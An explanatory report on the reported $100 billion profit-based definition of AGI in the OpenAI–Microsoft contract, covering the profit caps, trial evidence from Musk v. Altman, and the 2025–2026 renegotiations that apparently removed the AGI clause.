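# The reported $100 billion profit definition of AGI in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

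## What did the December 2024 report say, and how well is it supported?

In December 2024 The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported on an unpublished term in the agreement between OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its biggest outside investor. The term concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most of what people can do. Under the agreement as revised in 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. This mattered commercially because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology covered only what came before AGI. Other outlets soon shortened the story to say that OpenAI and Microsoft define AGI as $100 billion in profit, which is much simpler than the original report.

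### OpenAI's structure and Microsoft's money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). By early 2019 its leaders had decided that they would need billions of dollars for computing, and that no existing legal form would let them raise it while still putting the mission first. They set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, under the control of the nonprofit's board, and called it a "capped-profit" company in the post announcing the change (OpenAI, 2019).

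OpenAI agrees with each investor in advance on a maximum return, or cap. The investor collects profits up to the cap, and anything above it goes to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, OpenAI set the cap at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, on which the cap would apply only after the stake had returned $1 billion. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was. The sum of all the individual caps was the most that OpenAI would ever owe its investors, and the $100 billion in The Information's report is a sum of this kind.

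Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz. With the 2019 investment, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology. OpenAI (2019) explained in *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI* that it needed to cover its computing costs but that building a product would change its focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI later said on a web page about its structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, that the nonprofit's board determines when OpenAI has attained AGI and that an AGI system is "excluded from IP licenses". Microsoft's IP licence is its contractual right to use OpenAI's models and other intellectual property, and the terms that would end or limit that right once AGI arrived became known as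 the AGI clause.

The Information later reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy.

### A definition that invites dispute

The AGI clause required a definition of AGI, and OpenAI already had one. Its charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

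This definition works as a statement of purpose, but it leaves its main terms undefined for use as the trigger in a contract worth billions of dollars. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best specialists. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and each would give a different answer. Physical labour is economically valuable, so a system that can do all computer work but no physical work might or might not qualify, depending on how the parties weigh the two. A system that drafts contracts better than most lawyers but still needs a lawyer's approval may or may not be "highly autonomous". The parties also had opposite interests in settling these questions, since an early finding of AGI would free OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, while a late one would let Microsoft keep its licence for longer.

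OpenAI's public descriptions of AGI also varied. In the post announcing Microsoft's first investment, it described AGI as a system that could learn a subject "to the world-expert level", master more subjects than any one person could, and serve as a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. This description is much more focused on scholarship than the charter's. A system could take over most paid work without having anything like Marie Curie's abilities, and one that had mastered physics, mathematics and composition might still be useless at nursing or plumbing.

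The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that if a contract depends on knowing when AGI has arrived, the parties need "something a little more concrete". By the summer of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that AGI was within sight, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed such talk as "AGI hype", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises a later report by The Information. Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025) relayed that Microsoft by then wanted the clause removed.

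### What The Information wrote

The December 2024 article is behind a paywall, but Willison reproduces the key passage. OpenAI and Microsoft made the agreement in 2023 and had not disclosed it. Under its terms, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had built systems that "have the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its first backers, Microsoft among them. Those profits would total about $100 billion. The Information attributed both the condition and the figure to "documents OpenAI distributed to investors".

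On this account, $100 billion was the most that OpenAI's early backers could ever claim, not a measure of intelligence. The condition was that OpenAI's technology be able to generate enough profit to pay them in full. This has some logic, because profits beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit anyway. The contract would therefore set AGI at the point where the investors' claims were covered and the nonprofit's mission could take priority.

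The December 2024 report relied on investor documents that described the contract, not on the contract itself. A company risks a lawsuit if it misdescribes an important agreement to investors, so the documents are good evidence that the 2023 terms contained a profit test. They are weaker evidence for the test's exact wording, because a description written for investors can easily omit a qualifying phrase or a second condition, and a newspaper's paraphrase of that description can omit another.

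### How the report changed in the retelling

The reported condition was that the systems have the ability to generate the profits, but most of the coverage dropped the word "ability". The Verge's short item, *OpenAI, Microsoft, and the $100 billion AGI question* (2024), described AGI as "returning $100 billion or so in profits" and added that this would be difficult for a company with no path to profitability in sight. The Decoder's account of the June 2025 follow-up states that the AI would not have to earn the money for the clause to take effect. The profit test therefore called for a forecast, and a company that was still losing money could in principle have passed it with a convincing enough one. OpenAI's accounts alone could not have settled the matter, because somebody would have had to choose a method and judge what a system could earn.

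Sources differ on whether the $100 billion is an annual figure or a total. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* took it to be annual, but acknowledged that this was an assumption made without access to the original article. The wording Willison quotes is "maximum total profits", as one would expect, because a capped return limits what an investor can collect over the life of the investment. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, also refers to "cumulative investor profits". The difference is large, since a business that earned $10 billion a year would reach a $100 billion total in ten years but would never come near $100 billion a year.

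The hardest question is whether the profit test replaced the charter definition or was added to it. Maxwell (2024) treated it as a replacement in *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’*, published on the technology site Gizmodo, writing that the companies would consider AGI achieved "once" OpenAI had a system able to generate at least $100 billion. Changing "only when" to "once" makes the ability to earn that much sufficient for AGI, rather than a necessary condition that leaves room for other requirements.

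The better-supported reading is that the companies kept the charter wording and added to it. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a summary of the same December report, has AGI as systems that outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, "with one key addition", the profits. The Decoder's later summary likewise has the 2023 deal expanding the original clause. How the old and new parts fitted together is much less clear. In the December summary a system would have to meet both conditions. Outlook Business joins them with an "or", so that Microsoft would lose rights to new technology if OpenAI reached either contractual AGI or the profit figure. The follow-up report of June 2025 also points towards a separate trigger, since it has Microsoft's exclusive rights ending if OpenAI's board finds that the profit condition is met, with no mention of human performance.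 The choice between these readings decides the awkward cases:

| Reading of the 2023 terms | Found in | System that outperforms humans at most valuable work but could not earn $100 billion | System that could earn $100 billion but does not outperform humans at most valuable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit test replaces the charter definition | Maxwell | Not AGI | AGI |
| Both conditions required | The Decoder | Not AGI | Not AGI |
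| Either condition enough | Outlook Business | Clause takes effect | Clause takes effect |

Under any of these readings, the profit test was part of a private agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft about usage rights. It was not OpenAI's general definition of AGI, though some headlines presented it that way. OpenAI kept the definition in its charter and continued to use it to describe its mission.

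### Later evidence

WIRED covered the contract in June and July 2025 using its own sources, who called the profit test "sufficient AGI", so the report no longer rests on a single source. The Information's June 2025 follow-up used the same term and dated the test to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. Nobody has published the clause, so the unusual term they share most likely comes from the contract or from people who worked with it. In a joint statement of February 2026, which Willison quotes, OpenAI and Microsoft acknowledged a "contractual definition of AGI" and wrote that it was unchanged, but they did not disclose it.

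A lawsuit then made some of the paperwork public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued the company and its leaders in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the nonprofit mission, and named Microsoft as a co-defendant. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The exhibits included the original 36-page contract that OpenAI and Microsoft signed in 2019. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

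That is the charter definition with the plural made singular. The change could matter in a dispute, since several specialised products might together outperform people at most work even if no single one did. The quoted definition has no profit figure, but this doesn't refute the December 2024 report, because The Information was describing terms that the companies agreed in 2023, four years after they signed this document. If anything, the exhibit supports the idea that the companies added to the definition later, because it confirms that the contract already had a charter-style definition.

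Evidence from the trial also matched one of The Information's figures for the 2023 terms. In June 2025, it reported that the maximum profits due to Microsoft were $92 billion at the time of the deal. Nearly a year later, Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board from the company's president, Brad Smith, which projected a $92 billion return, according to GeekWire's report from the hearing. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives the same figure, citing Microsoft's planning documents. Reporters who had that number right in 2025 clearly had access to people or papers close to the deal. The match does not confirm the $100 billion total, however, and an expert witness at the trial put the amount due to all investors at $275 billion.

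The text of the 2023 definition does not appear to have become public, at the trial or since. Details of the 2023 agreement came from the memo, lawyers' questions and witness testimony. Musk's lawyer pointed out that the 2023 terms had widened Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology to include AGI, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. This is hard to reconcile with accounts in which AGI would have ended Microsoft's access. It does agree with a detail that got much less attention in December 2024, when a source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. The existence of a profit test is therefore better documented than what would have happened once OpenAI passed it.

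The court also did not have to interpret the definition. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that the case was not a technical one and kept both sides from going into detail on the risks of AGI. The Information said the subject had "eluded direct discussion" throughout the trial. On 18 May 2026 the court dismissed Musk's claims after the jury found that he had sued too late (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

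## Where did the $100 billion figure come from, and how far away was it?

The $100 billion was the sum of the caps on early investors' returns, so it depended on how much they had invested and what multiples OpenAI had promised them. Most of those terms stayed private until the Musk v. Altman trial, where exhibits and testimony disclosed enough of them to roughly reconstruct the total.

### Adding up the caps

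The cap of 100 times the investment applied only to the first round. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it expected lower multiples in later rounds, as it made progress and investors took on less risk. A trial exhibit lists early backers. According to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*, Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation put in $50 million each, the University of Michigan $20 million, a Y Combinator fund $10 million and the trust of Google's Paul Buchheit $3 million. Michigan's stake had a "target redemption" value of $2 billion, which is 100 times what it paid. If the others had the same multiple, OpenAI could owe at most $13.3 billion on these five investments, which total $133 million.

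The $2 billion was a cap that OpenAI and the University of Michigan had agreed in advance, but some coverage mistook it for a valuation. The Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer* described the stake as worth an estimated $2 billion once OpenAI goes public. Michigan has held ordinary shares since October 2025, and they could be worth more or less than $2 billion.

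Later investors negotiated their own caps. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* collects what was public about them, including a remark by Altman in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Microsoft's terms fit that description, since the $92 billion return in Brad Smith's January 2023 memo was about 7 times the company's cumulative investment of $13 billion.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk as an expert witness, put the total for all investors at $275 billion. Luciano-Adams reported that this total included a target for the nonprofit, because the 2023 agreement treated the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed as a $60.8 million investment.

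| Investor | Investment | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five early backers in the exhibit | $133 million | $13.3 billion, if all had Michigan's terms | 100 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | $60.8 million in intellectual property | $6.08 billion | 100 |
| Microsoft | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |
| All investors under the 2023 agreement | not reported | $275 billion | not reported |

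The $100 billion therefore cannot have covered everyone. The Information's wording limited it to OpenAI's "earliest investors, including Microsoft". The figure may combine Microsoft's $92 billion with the early backers' $13.3 billion, for a total of $105.3 billion, which a reporter could fairly call "about $100 billion". If so, Microsoft's share was almost nine-tenths of the total, and the profit test would have been close to a test of whether OpenAI could pay Microsoft in full.

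This is an inference, because Smith's memo concerned Microsoft's return and the reports of Nadella's testimony do not connect it with the profit test. The sum is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a different calculation gives almost the same answer. The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) relays a report by Fortune, which had seen documents describing the deal. Under the deal they described, Microsoft would get $92 billion in profits and its $13 billion back, a total of $105 billion without counting any other investor. In both calculations, most of the money goes to Microsoft.

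Fortune published the $92 billion figure in January 2023, more than two years before The Information used it in June 2025. The Information's number matches the trial evidence, but that does little to show that its reporters had seen the contract, since they could have taken the number from earlier news.

### A threshold that may have been rising

According to GeekWire, a footnote in Smith's memo showed that the caps would also rise by 20% a year starting in 2025. Luciano-Adams adds that Microsoft's target would also rise with inflation, and that the 20% increases would continue until OpenAI had met the target. In 2023, news reports had described such an increase, but OpenAI had not acknowledged it when the forum post on the caps appeared.

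Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the court that the increases would more than double the $92 billion in less than four years. That is true only if each 20% increase applies to the previous year's total. Four such increases would multiply $92 billion by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, bringing it to about $191 billion. Four increases of 20% of the original amount would bring it to about $166 billion.

The table below assumes annual compounding from 2025, no payments to Microsoft in the meantime and no inflation. The last column shows what the $100 billion would have become if it had risen at the same rate.

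| After the increase for | Microsoft's target | Profit test, if it followed the caps |
|---|---|---|
| No increase yet | $92 billion | $100 billion |
| 2025 | $110 billion | $120 billion |
| 2026 | $132 billion | $144 billion |
| 2027 | $159 billion | $173 billion |
| 2028 | $191 billion | $207 billion |

No available source shows whether the profit threshold rose with the caps. In the passage that Willison reproduces, the condition is the ability to generate the maximum profits to which the investors "are entitled", and the $100 billion appears only in the next sentence, as the total shown in the documents. Read literally, the condition was a formula and $100 billion was its value at one moment, so the threshold would have risen whenever the caps did. But the passage is a journalist's paraphrase of a document for investors, and the contract could have set a fixed dollar amount. In December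 2024, before the caps first increased, both versions would have given the same figure.

The difference would soon have been large, because the first increase alone would have added $18.4 billion to Microsoft's target, several times OpenAI's annual revenue at the time. A moving threshold would also have favoured Microsoft, since each year of delay would have made the test harder to pass. Either way, Schizer testified, the increases would reduce the profits left over for the nonprofit. Nadella answered Molo that Microsoft had taken a real risk, and that the return could as easily have been zero or negative.

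### OpenAI's finances in 2024 and 2026

At the end of 2024 OpenAI was losing more each year than it collected in revenue. Windows Central's *A leaked document suggests OpenAI will hit AGI* put revenue at $3.5 billion and costs at $7 billion for training models and $1.5 billion for staff, a loss of $5 billion. Heise's *General artificial intelligence* gives the same expected loss for 2024. Windows Central also cited a projection that OpenAI could lose $44 billion before making a profit in 2029.

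On that projection, OpenAI could not have started to accumulate $100 billion in actual profits until the end of the decade. By then, a threshold tied to the caps would already have passed $200 billion. The reported wording also doesn't cover whether earlier losses would be subtracted from profits. If they were, OpenAI would have needed to earn $144 billion from 2029 onwards to reach $100 billion.

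Two years later, both revenue and losses are many times larger. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compiles figures that OpenAI gave investors in November 2026 and figures that The Wall Street Journal found in documents on the results. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times its level a year earlier. The adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, rose to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. Including stock-based pay, the third-quarter operating loss was about $13.5 billion, according to the Financial Times.

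The projections have grown as well. On 1 December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Cash burn is the amount by which spending exceeds the money coming in, which differs somewhat from an accounting loss. OpenAI now expects to burn about as much cash in one year as the total it was projected in 2024 to lose before its first profit. The two-year total of $85 billion is not far short of the $100 billion profit test. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a July 2026 OpenAI presentation that forecast a combined cash outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030.

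OpenAI also expects its revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. If every dollar of revenue were profit, which is impossible but gives a minimum time, OpenAI would have needed almost 29 years to make $100 billion at its 2024 level. It would need two and a half years at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, and a little less than one year at the rate forecast for 2027. The $100 billion no longer seems absurdly large compared with OpenAI's sales, although the company is spending far more than it did in 2024.

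### What losses can show about earning power

The profit test concerned what OpenAI's systems could earn, so the company's losses do not by themselves show that it was failing the test. Much of the spending goes on models that are not yet for sale. Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, have both suggested that AI models cover their own costs while the companies that build them lose money. The research group Epoch AI explains how this could happen. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and then brings in $6 billion more than it costs to run, for a surplus of $4 billion. If the company spends $10 billion on the next model in the year that the $6 billion comes in, it reports a $4 billion loss for that year. As long as each model costs much more than the last, the losses can keep growing even though every model covers its own costs.

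Epoch AI warns against taking the two chief executives at their word, since both have reason to sound optimistic. It used public reporting to make its own estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it called an educated guess. Outsiders cannot do much better without OpenAI's accounts for each model.

There is also a reason to count at least part of the development spending against a model's earnings. A company that stopped building new models would save billions at first, but it would lose customers as competitors improved, and the current model would stop producing a surplus long before the total reached $100 billion. On this view, the next model is partly an expense of keeping today's revenue, and a forecast that left it out would overstate the profits of almost any successful product.

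Anthropic's results suggest that a company can sell advanced AI without losing money on OpenAI's scale. It reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of only $567 million. Dina points out that the revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic includes what its cloud partners sell for it, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. But this difference is too small to explain the gap in losses, which suggests that OpenAI's losses reflect its spending decisions at least as much as what its models can earn.

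Investors have long behaved as if OpenAI would earn more than $100 billion. It raised money at a valuation of about $157 billion in late 2024 and $852 billion in March 2026. Buying shares at those prices makes little sense for anyone who expects the company's lifetime profits to be less than $100 billion. But a valuation is a poor substitute for the profit test, because shareholders are also paying for systems that OpenAI has yet to build, while the reported condition applied to systems it "has developed". An investor could reasonably have valued OpenAI at $157 billion in 2024 while believing that none of its existing models would ever earn a tenth of that.

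The losses do give good evidence that OpenAI's finances are hard to predict. The expected cash burn for 2026 is about 80% higher than the company had forecast. A test based on the ability to generate profit requires a projection over many years, and OpenAI's recent projections have been badly wrong within a year.

### The removal of the caps

In its October 2025 recapitalisation, OpenAI removed the profit caps from which the $100 billion figure came. It turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests, and replaced the investors' profit shares with ordinary shares. Altman had signalled the change in a letter that May. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes him as writing that the "complex capped-profit structure" had made sense "when it looked like there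 might be one dominant AGI effort".

Microsoft received about 27% of the new company and the nonprofit about 26%. The change eliminated the cap on Microsoft's returns, according to Piedmont Exedra's coverage of Nadella's testimony. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps in exchange for its shares, which OpenAI representatives valued at close to $200 billion during the trial. At that valuation, Microsoft's slightly larger stake would be worth about twice its old $92 billion target.

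After this, the profit that the earliest investors were entitled to was no longer capped. If the 2023 terms had expressed the profit test as a formula based on the caps, the companies would have had to rewrite or drop it. A fixed sum of $100 billion could have stayed in the contract, but it would no longer have matched anything OpenAI owed.

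## How could a board declaration have ended Microsoft's access?

Until October 2025, the profit test was part of a procedure by which OpenAI could cut Microsoft off from its newest technology. The first step was a formal declaration by the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that the company had reached AGI. Journalists who spoke to people familiar with the contract gave different accounts of what would happen next. The most detailed is in Steven Levy's July 2025 WIRED article about the AGI clause.

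### Two findings and how Microsoft could dispute them

In Levy's account, OpenAI's board first had to determine that a model met the charter's definition of AGI, which meant outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft had no right to approve this decision and could contest it only by suing.

A lawsuit would have given Microsoft little protection. Microsoft could have accused OpenAI of bad faith, but Windows Central warned that the case might have dragged on for a very long time. AI models go out of date within months, so Microsoft could have lost its customers before winning in court, unless a judge ordered OpenAI to keep supplying new models during the case. Bad faith would also have been hard to prove, because the charter's definition is so vague that directors could honestly have believed that a wide range of models met it. Microsoft would probably have needed evidence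 of the directors' motives as well as a better reading of the definition.

The board then had to find, on evidence of future profits, that the model was "sufficient AGI", meaning it passed the profit test. This finding required Microsoft's acceptance, but Microsoft could not dispute it unreasonably. Companies often put wording like this in contracts so that one side can refuse for a good reason but not out of pure self-interest. Microsoft could not have refused just because agreeing would cost it billions of dollars, but it could have objected to a forecast that ignored competitors or assumed customers would pay the same prices for ten years.

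The Information described Microsoft's role differently in June 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, it reported that Microsoft had to approve the method for calculating whether OpenAI's technology could earn enough. This could have given Microsoft more power than Levy described, or less. Before the companies agreed on a method, Microsoft could have delayed the finding by disputing how many years of profit to count or whether to subtract the cost of building the next model. Once they had agreed, OpenAI's board could have done the calculation without asking Microsoft again.

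Microsoft had no seat on the board that would make these findings. One of its executives, Michael Wetter, testified that it had "zero voting rights", according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from the Musk case. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it did not consult Microsoft, and Nadella heard the news only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. The board could have declared AGI with as little warning. But Microsoft gained some informal influence in the days that followed, when Altman asked its executives about candidates for a new board. Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, rejected some of them.

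### What Microsoft would have lost and kept

According to WIRED, Microsoft would have lost access to new models and its claim on OpenAI's cloud business, but would have kept the models that came before AGI. Futurism, citing a report in The Wall Street Journal, described the result as the end of the existing partnership.

The cloud business may have mattered to Microsoft as much as the models. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found in the court filings, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure, its cloud service, than from any capped return on its investment. By her reasoning, the AGI clause threatened the most valuable part of the deal.

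The older models would have kept Microsoft's existing products running, but competitors would soon have had better models. The Wall Street Journal reported that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, which would have made it difficult to build a replacement. OpenAI's announcement of the October 2025 terms supports this report, since it lists Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI, alone or with others, among the changes.

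Microsoft was also struggling to match OpenAI's models. It had hired Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of the rival company Inflection AI, partly to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. The Information reported that Suleyman had trouble reproducing OpenAI's work and complained for weeks that OpenAI was not sharing what the contract required. Microsoft could buy from other developers. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, notes that Microsoft was already offering Anthropic's Claude models in Microsoft 365 and Excel. A declaration would have weakened Microsoft's AI products and given its rivals an advantage, but would not have left it without advanced AI.

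### One declaration under four accounts

According to Windows Central, The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI's executives were discussing whether to declare AGI by releasing a coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software with little supervision. The agent would have been better than an advanced human programmer.

Such an agent probably would not have met the charter definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work. Programming is a small part of the economy. OpenAI could have argued that software can automate many other jobs, so a system that can write any program can indirectly do far more than a programmer's work. This argument counts work that the agent's programs might do one day as work that the agent can already do, but Microsoft would have had to go to court to challenge it.

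Suppose OpenAI's board had made the declaration in the summer of 2025. In Levy's account, Microsoft would have kept its access at first, because OpenAI would still have needed to show that the coding agent could earn about $100 billion in profit. If OpenAI forecast that 10 million programmers would each pay $2,000 a year, at a 25% profit margin, the agent would make $5 billion a year and take 20 years to reach the total. Microsoft could reasonably have doubted that anyone would still be paying for a 2025 coding agent in 2045. If OpenAI instead assumed a price of $10,000 a year, because the agent would replace some of its customers' staff, and a 50% margin, the agent would reach $100 billion in two years. Microsoft's access would have depended on whether it had good grounds for rejecting the more optimistic assumptions.

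According to WIRED's June 2025 report, published a month before Levy's article, a finding of AGI under the charter was enough by itself to end Microsoft's access to new models. OpenAI could have declared the coding agent to be AGI and withheld it and every later model without forecasting any profits. Microsoft would have kept only the earlier models while it tried to overturn the declaration.

The Information's June 2025 report also said that a finding of AGI under the charter would end Microsoft's access, but that meeting the profit test would end only its *exclusive* rights. Taken literally, losing exclusivity is much milder, because Microsoft could have kept selling the coding agent, though Amazon and Google could have sold it too. OpenAI's board could then have either cut Microsoft off under the charter definition, risking a lawsuit, or used the profit test to let other cloud companies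 sell the agent, once Microsoft had approved the method.

The source who spoke to The Information in December 2024 gave the account most favourable to Microsoft. According to The Decoder's summary, the source said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Microsoft would then have received the coding agent and about five more years of new models despite the declaration. It might still have lost its exclusive rights or the cloud business, since the source's reported remark doesn't cover them. Musk's lawyer argued at the trial that the 2023 terms had extended Microsoft's access to AGI, which fits this account best.

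Some of these differences would disappear if a declaration ended only Microsoft's exclusive rights and left it with ordinary access until 2030, but that would not explain why WIRED twice reported that Microsoft would lose new models altogether. The companies were negotiating over the clause at the time, so the sources may also have described the contract in ways that suited their own side. There is no sound way to choose between the accounts without the text of the 2023 agreement.

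### The clause as bargaining power in 2025

OpenAI could not carry out its 2025 recapitalisation without Microsoft's consent. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found in the filings, listed "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, that needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, which gave it an effective veto. Wetter testified that these approval rights covered the recapitalisation.

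The veto put OpenAI under pressure because SoftBank and other investors had made some of their funding conditional on the restructuring. Microsoft could wait, and according to The Decoder's summary of The Information's report, it threatened to stall the talks, which would have derailed OpenAI's plan to go public but left Microsoft's rights to revenue and future profits intact.

The AGI clause made waiting riskier for Microsoft, because each new model made a declaration easier to defend. Microsoft had built its AI products on OpenAI's technology, and even a small chance of losing it was a serious risk, so OpenAI could benefit from threatening a declaration without having a strong legal case. Carrying out the threat would have been much less attractive, because Microsoft would almost certainly have sued and blocked the restructuring OpenAI needed by withholding its consent. Both chief executives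 had a commercial reason for their public views on AGI, since Altman's confidence that it was near made the threat more credible and Nadella's scepticism made it less so.

Microsoft wanted to remove the clause and keep its IP licence beyond 2030. OpenAI refused to give up the clause and wanted to pay Microsoft less than the existing 20% of its revenue. The companies discussed replacing AGI in the contract with artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any human. This would have postponed the trigger but required them to define an even more speculative term.

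The Wall Street Journal reported that some Microsoft executives were sceptical of the clause from the start but agreed to it because the company was behind in AI. The Information instead reported that executives had few reservations, though both accounts could be true of different executives.

The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to be careful about how it described AGI in public. In June 2025 WIRED reported on an unpublished OpenAI paper, known as "Five Levels", that set out a scale for classifying AI systems' capabilities. WIRED's sources thought that publishing it could make a declaration harder. If OpenAI had declared a model to be AGI after its own researchers had placed similar models low on the scale, Microsoft could have used the paper as evidence of bad faith. OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back to protect its partnership with Microsoft.

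A March 2025 OpenAI blog post gives the denial some support. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI wrote that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in one sudden leap, but as part of "a series of systems of increasing usefulness". OpenAI published this during the negotiations, even though it was also awkward for a contract that depended on a single moment of achieving AGI, and Microsoft could have cited it in a dispute. But a general remark about gradual progress is less risky than a scale with defined levels, so the post does not settle why the paper stayed unpublished.

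### The terms that replaced the clause

The companies signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025 and gave themselves 45 days to settle the details. On 28 October OpenAI (2025) announced the new agreement in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI, subject to safety guardrails.

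Had OpenAI declared the coding agent to be AGI under these terms, Microsoft would have kept both the agent and its successors until the end of 2032. A verified declaration would still have cost it a good deal:

- It would have lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through Azure.
- It would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted through 2030.
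- OpenAI would have stopped paying it a share of revenue. If the 20% share applied to all of the $35 billion that OpenAI expects to take in during 2026, this would be worth $7 billion a year.

OpenAI therefore still had a strong financial reason to declare AGI, but could no longer do so alone. Nolan called the panel a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly worried that OpenAI would use a high-performing model to declare AGI too early. The announcement did not name the panel's members, explain who would choose them or give the definition they would apply, so it is hard to judge how much the panel protected Microsoft.

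Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property for this before a declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI said these limits were much higher than the computing power then used to train leading models. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, although OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that Microsoft had traded away an exclusive role it was already struggling to fulfill.

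On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that the October terms still applied. The companies wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were "unchanged". The statement does not show whether the 2023 profit test was still in the contract, though people have sometimes used it as evidence about that test. The companies were comparing the terms with those of October 2025, by which time they had already removed the caps and rewritten the agreement.

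The Amazon partnership soon led to another change. OpenAI wanted to sell its products on Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft worried that this would breach the Azure agreement, according to The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves. OpenAI (2026) announced them on 27 April in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue it earns from selling OpenAI's models.

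The April announcement does not mention AGI or the expert panel. Commentators inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone. Willison added the caveat "as far as I can tell", and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) called the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause. The Decoder reported the clause's end as fact and said Microsoft's licence was independent of technological progress, but in OpenAI's announcement the phrase describes only the revenue payments.

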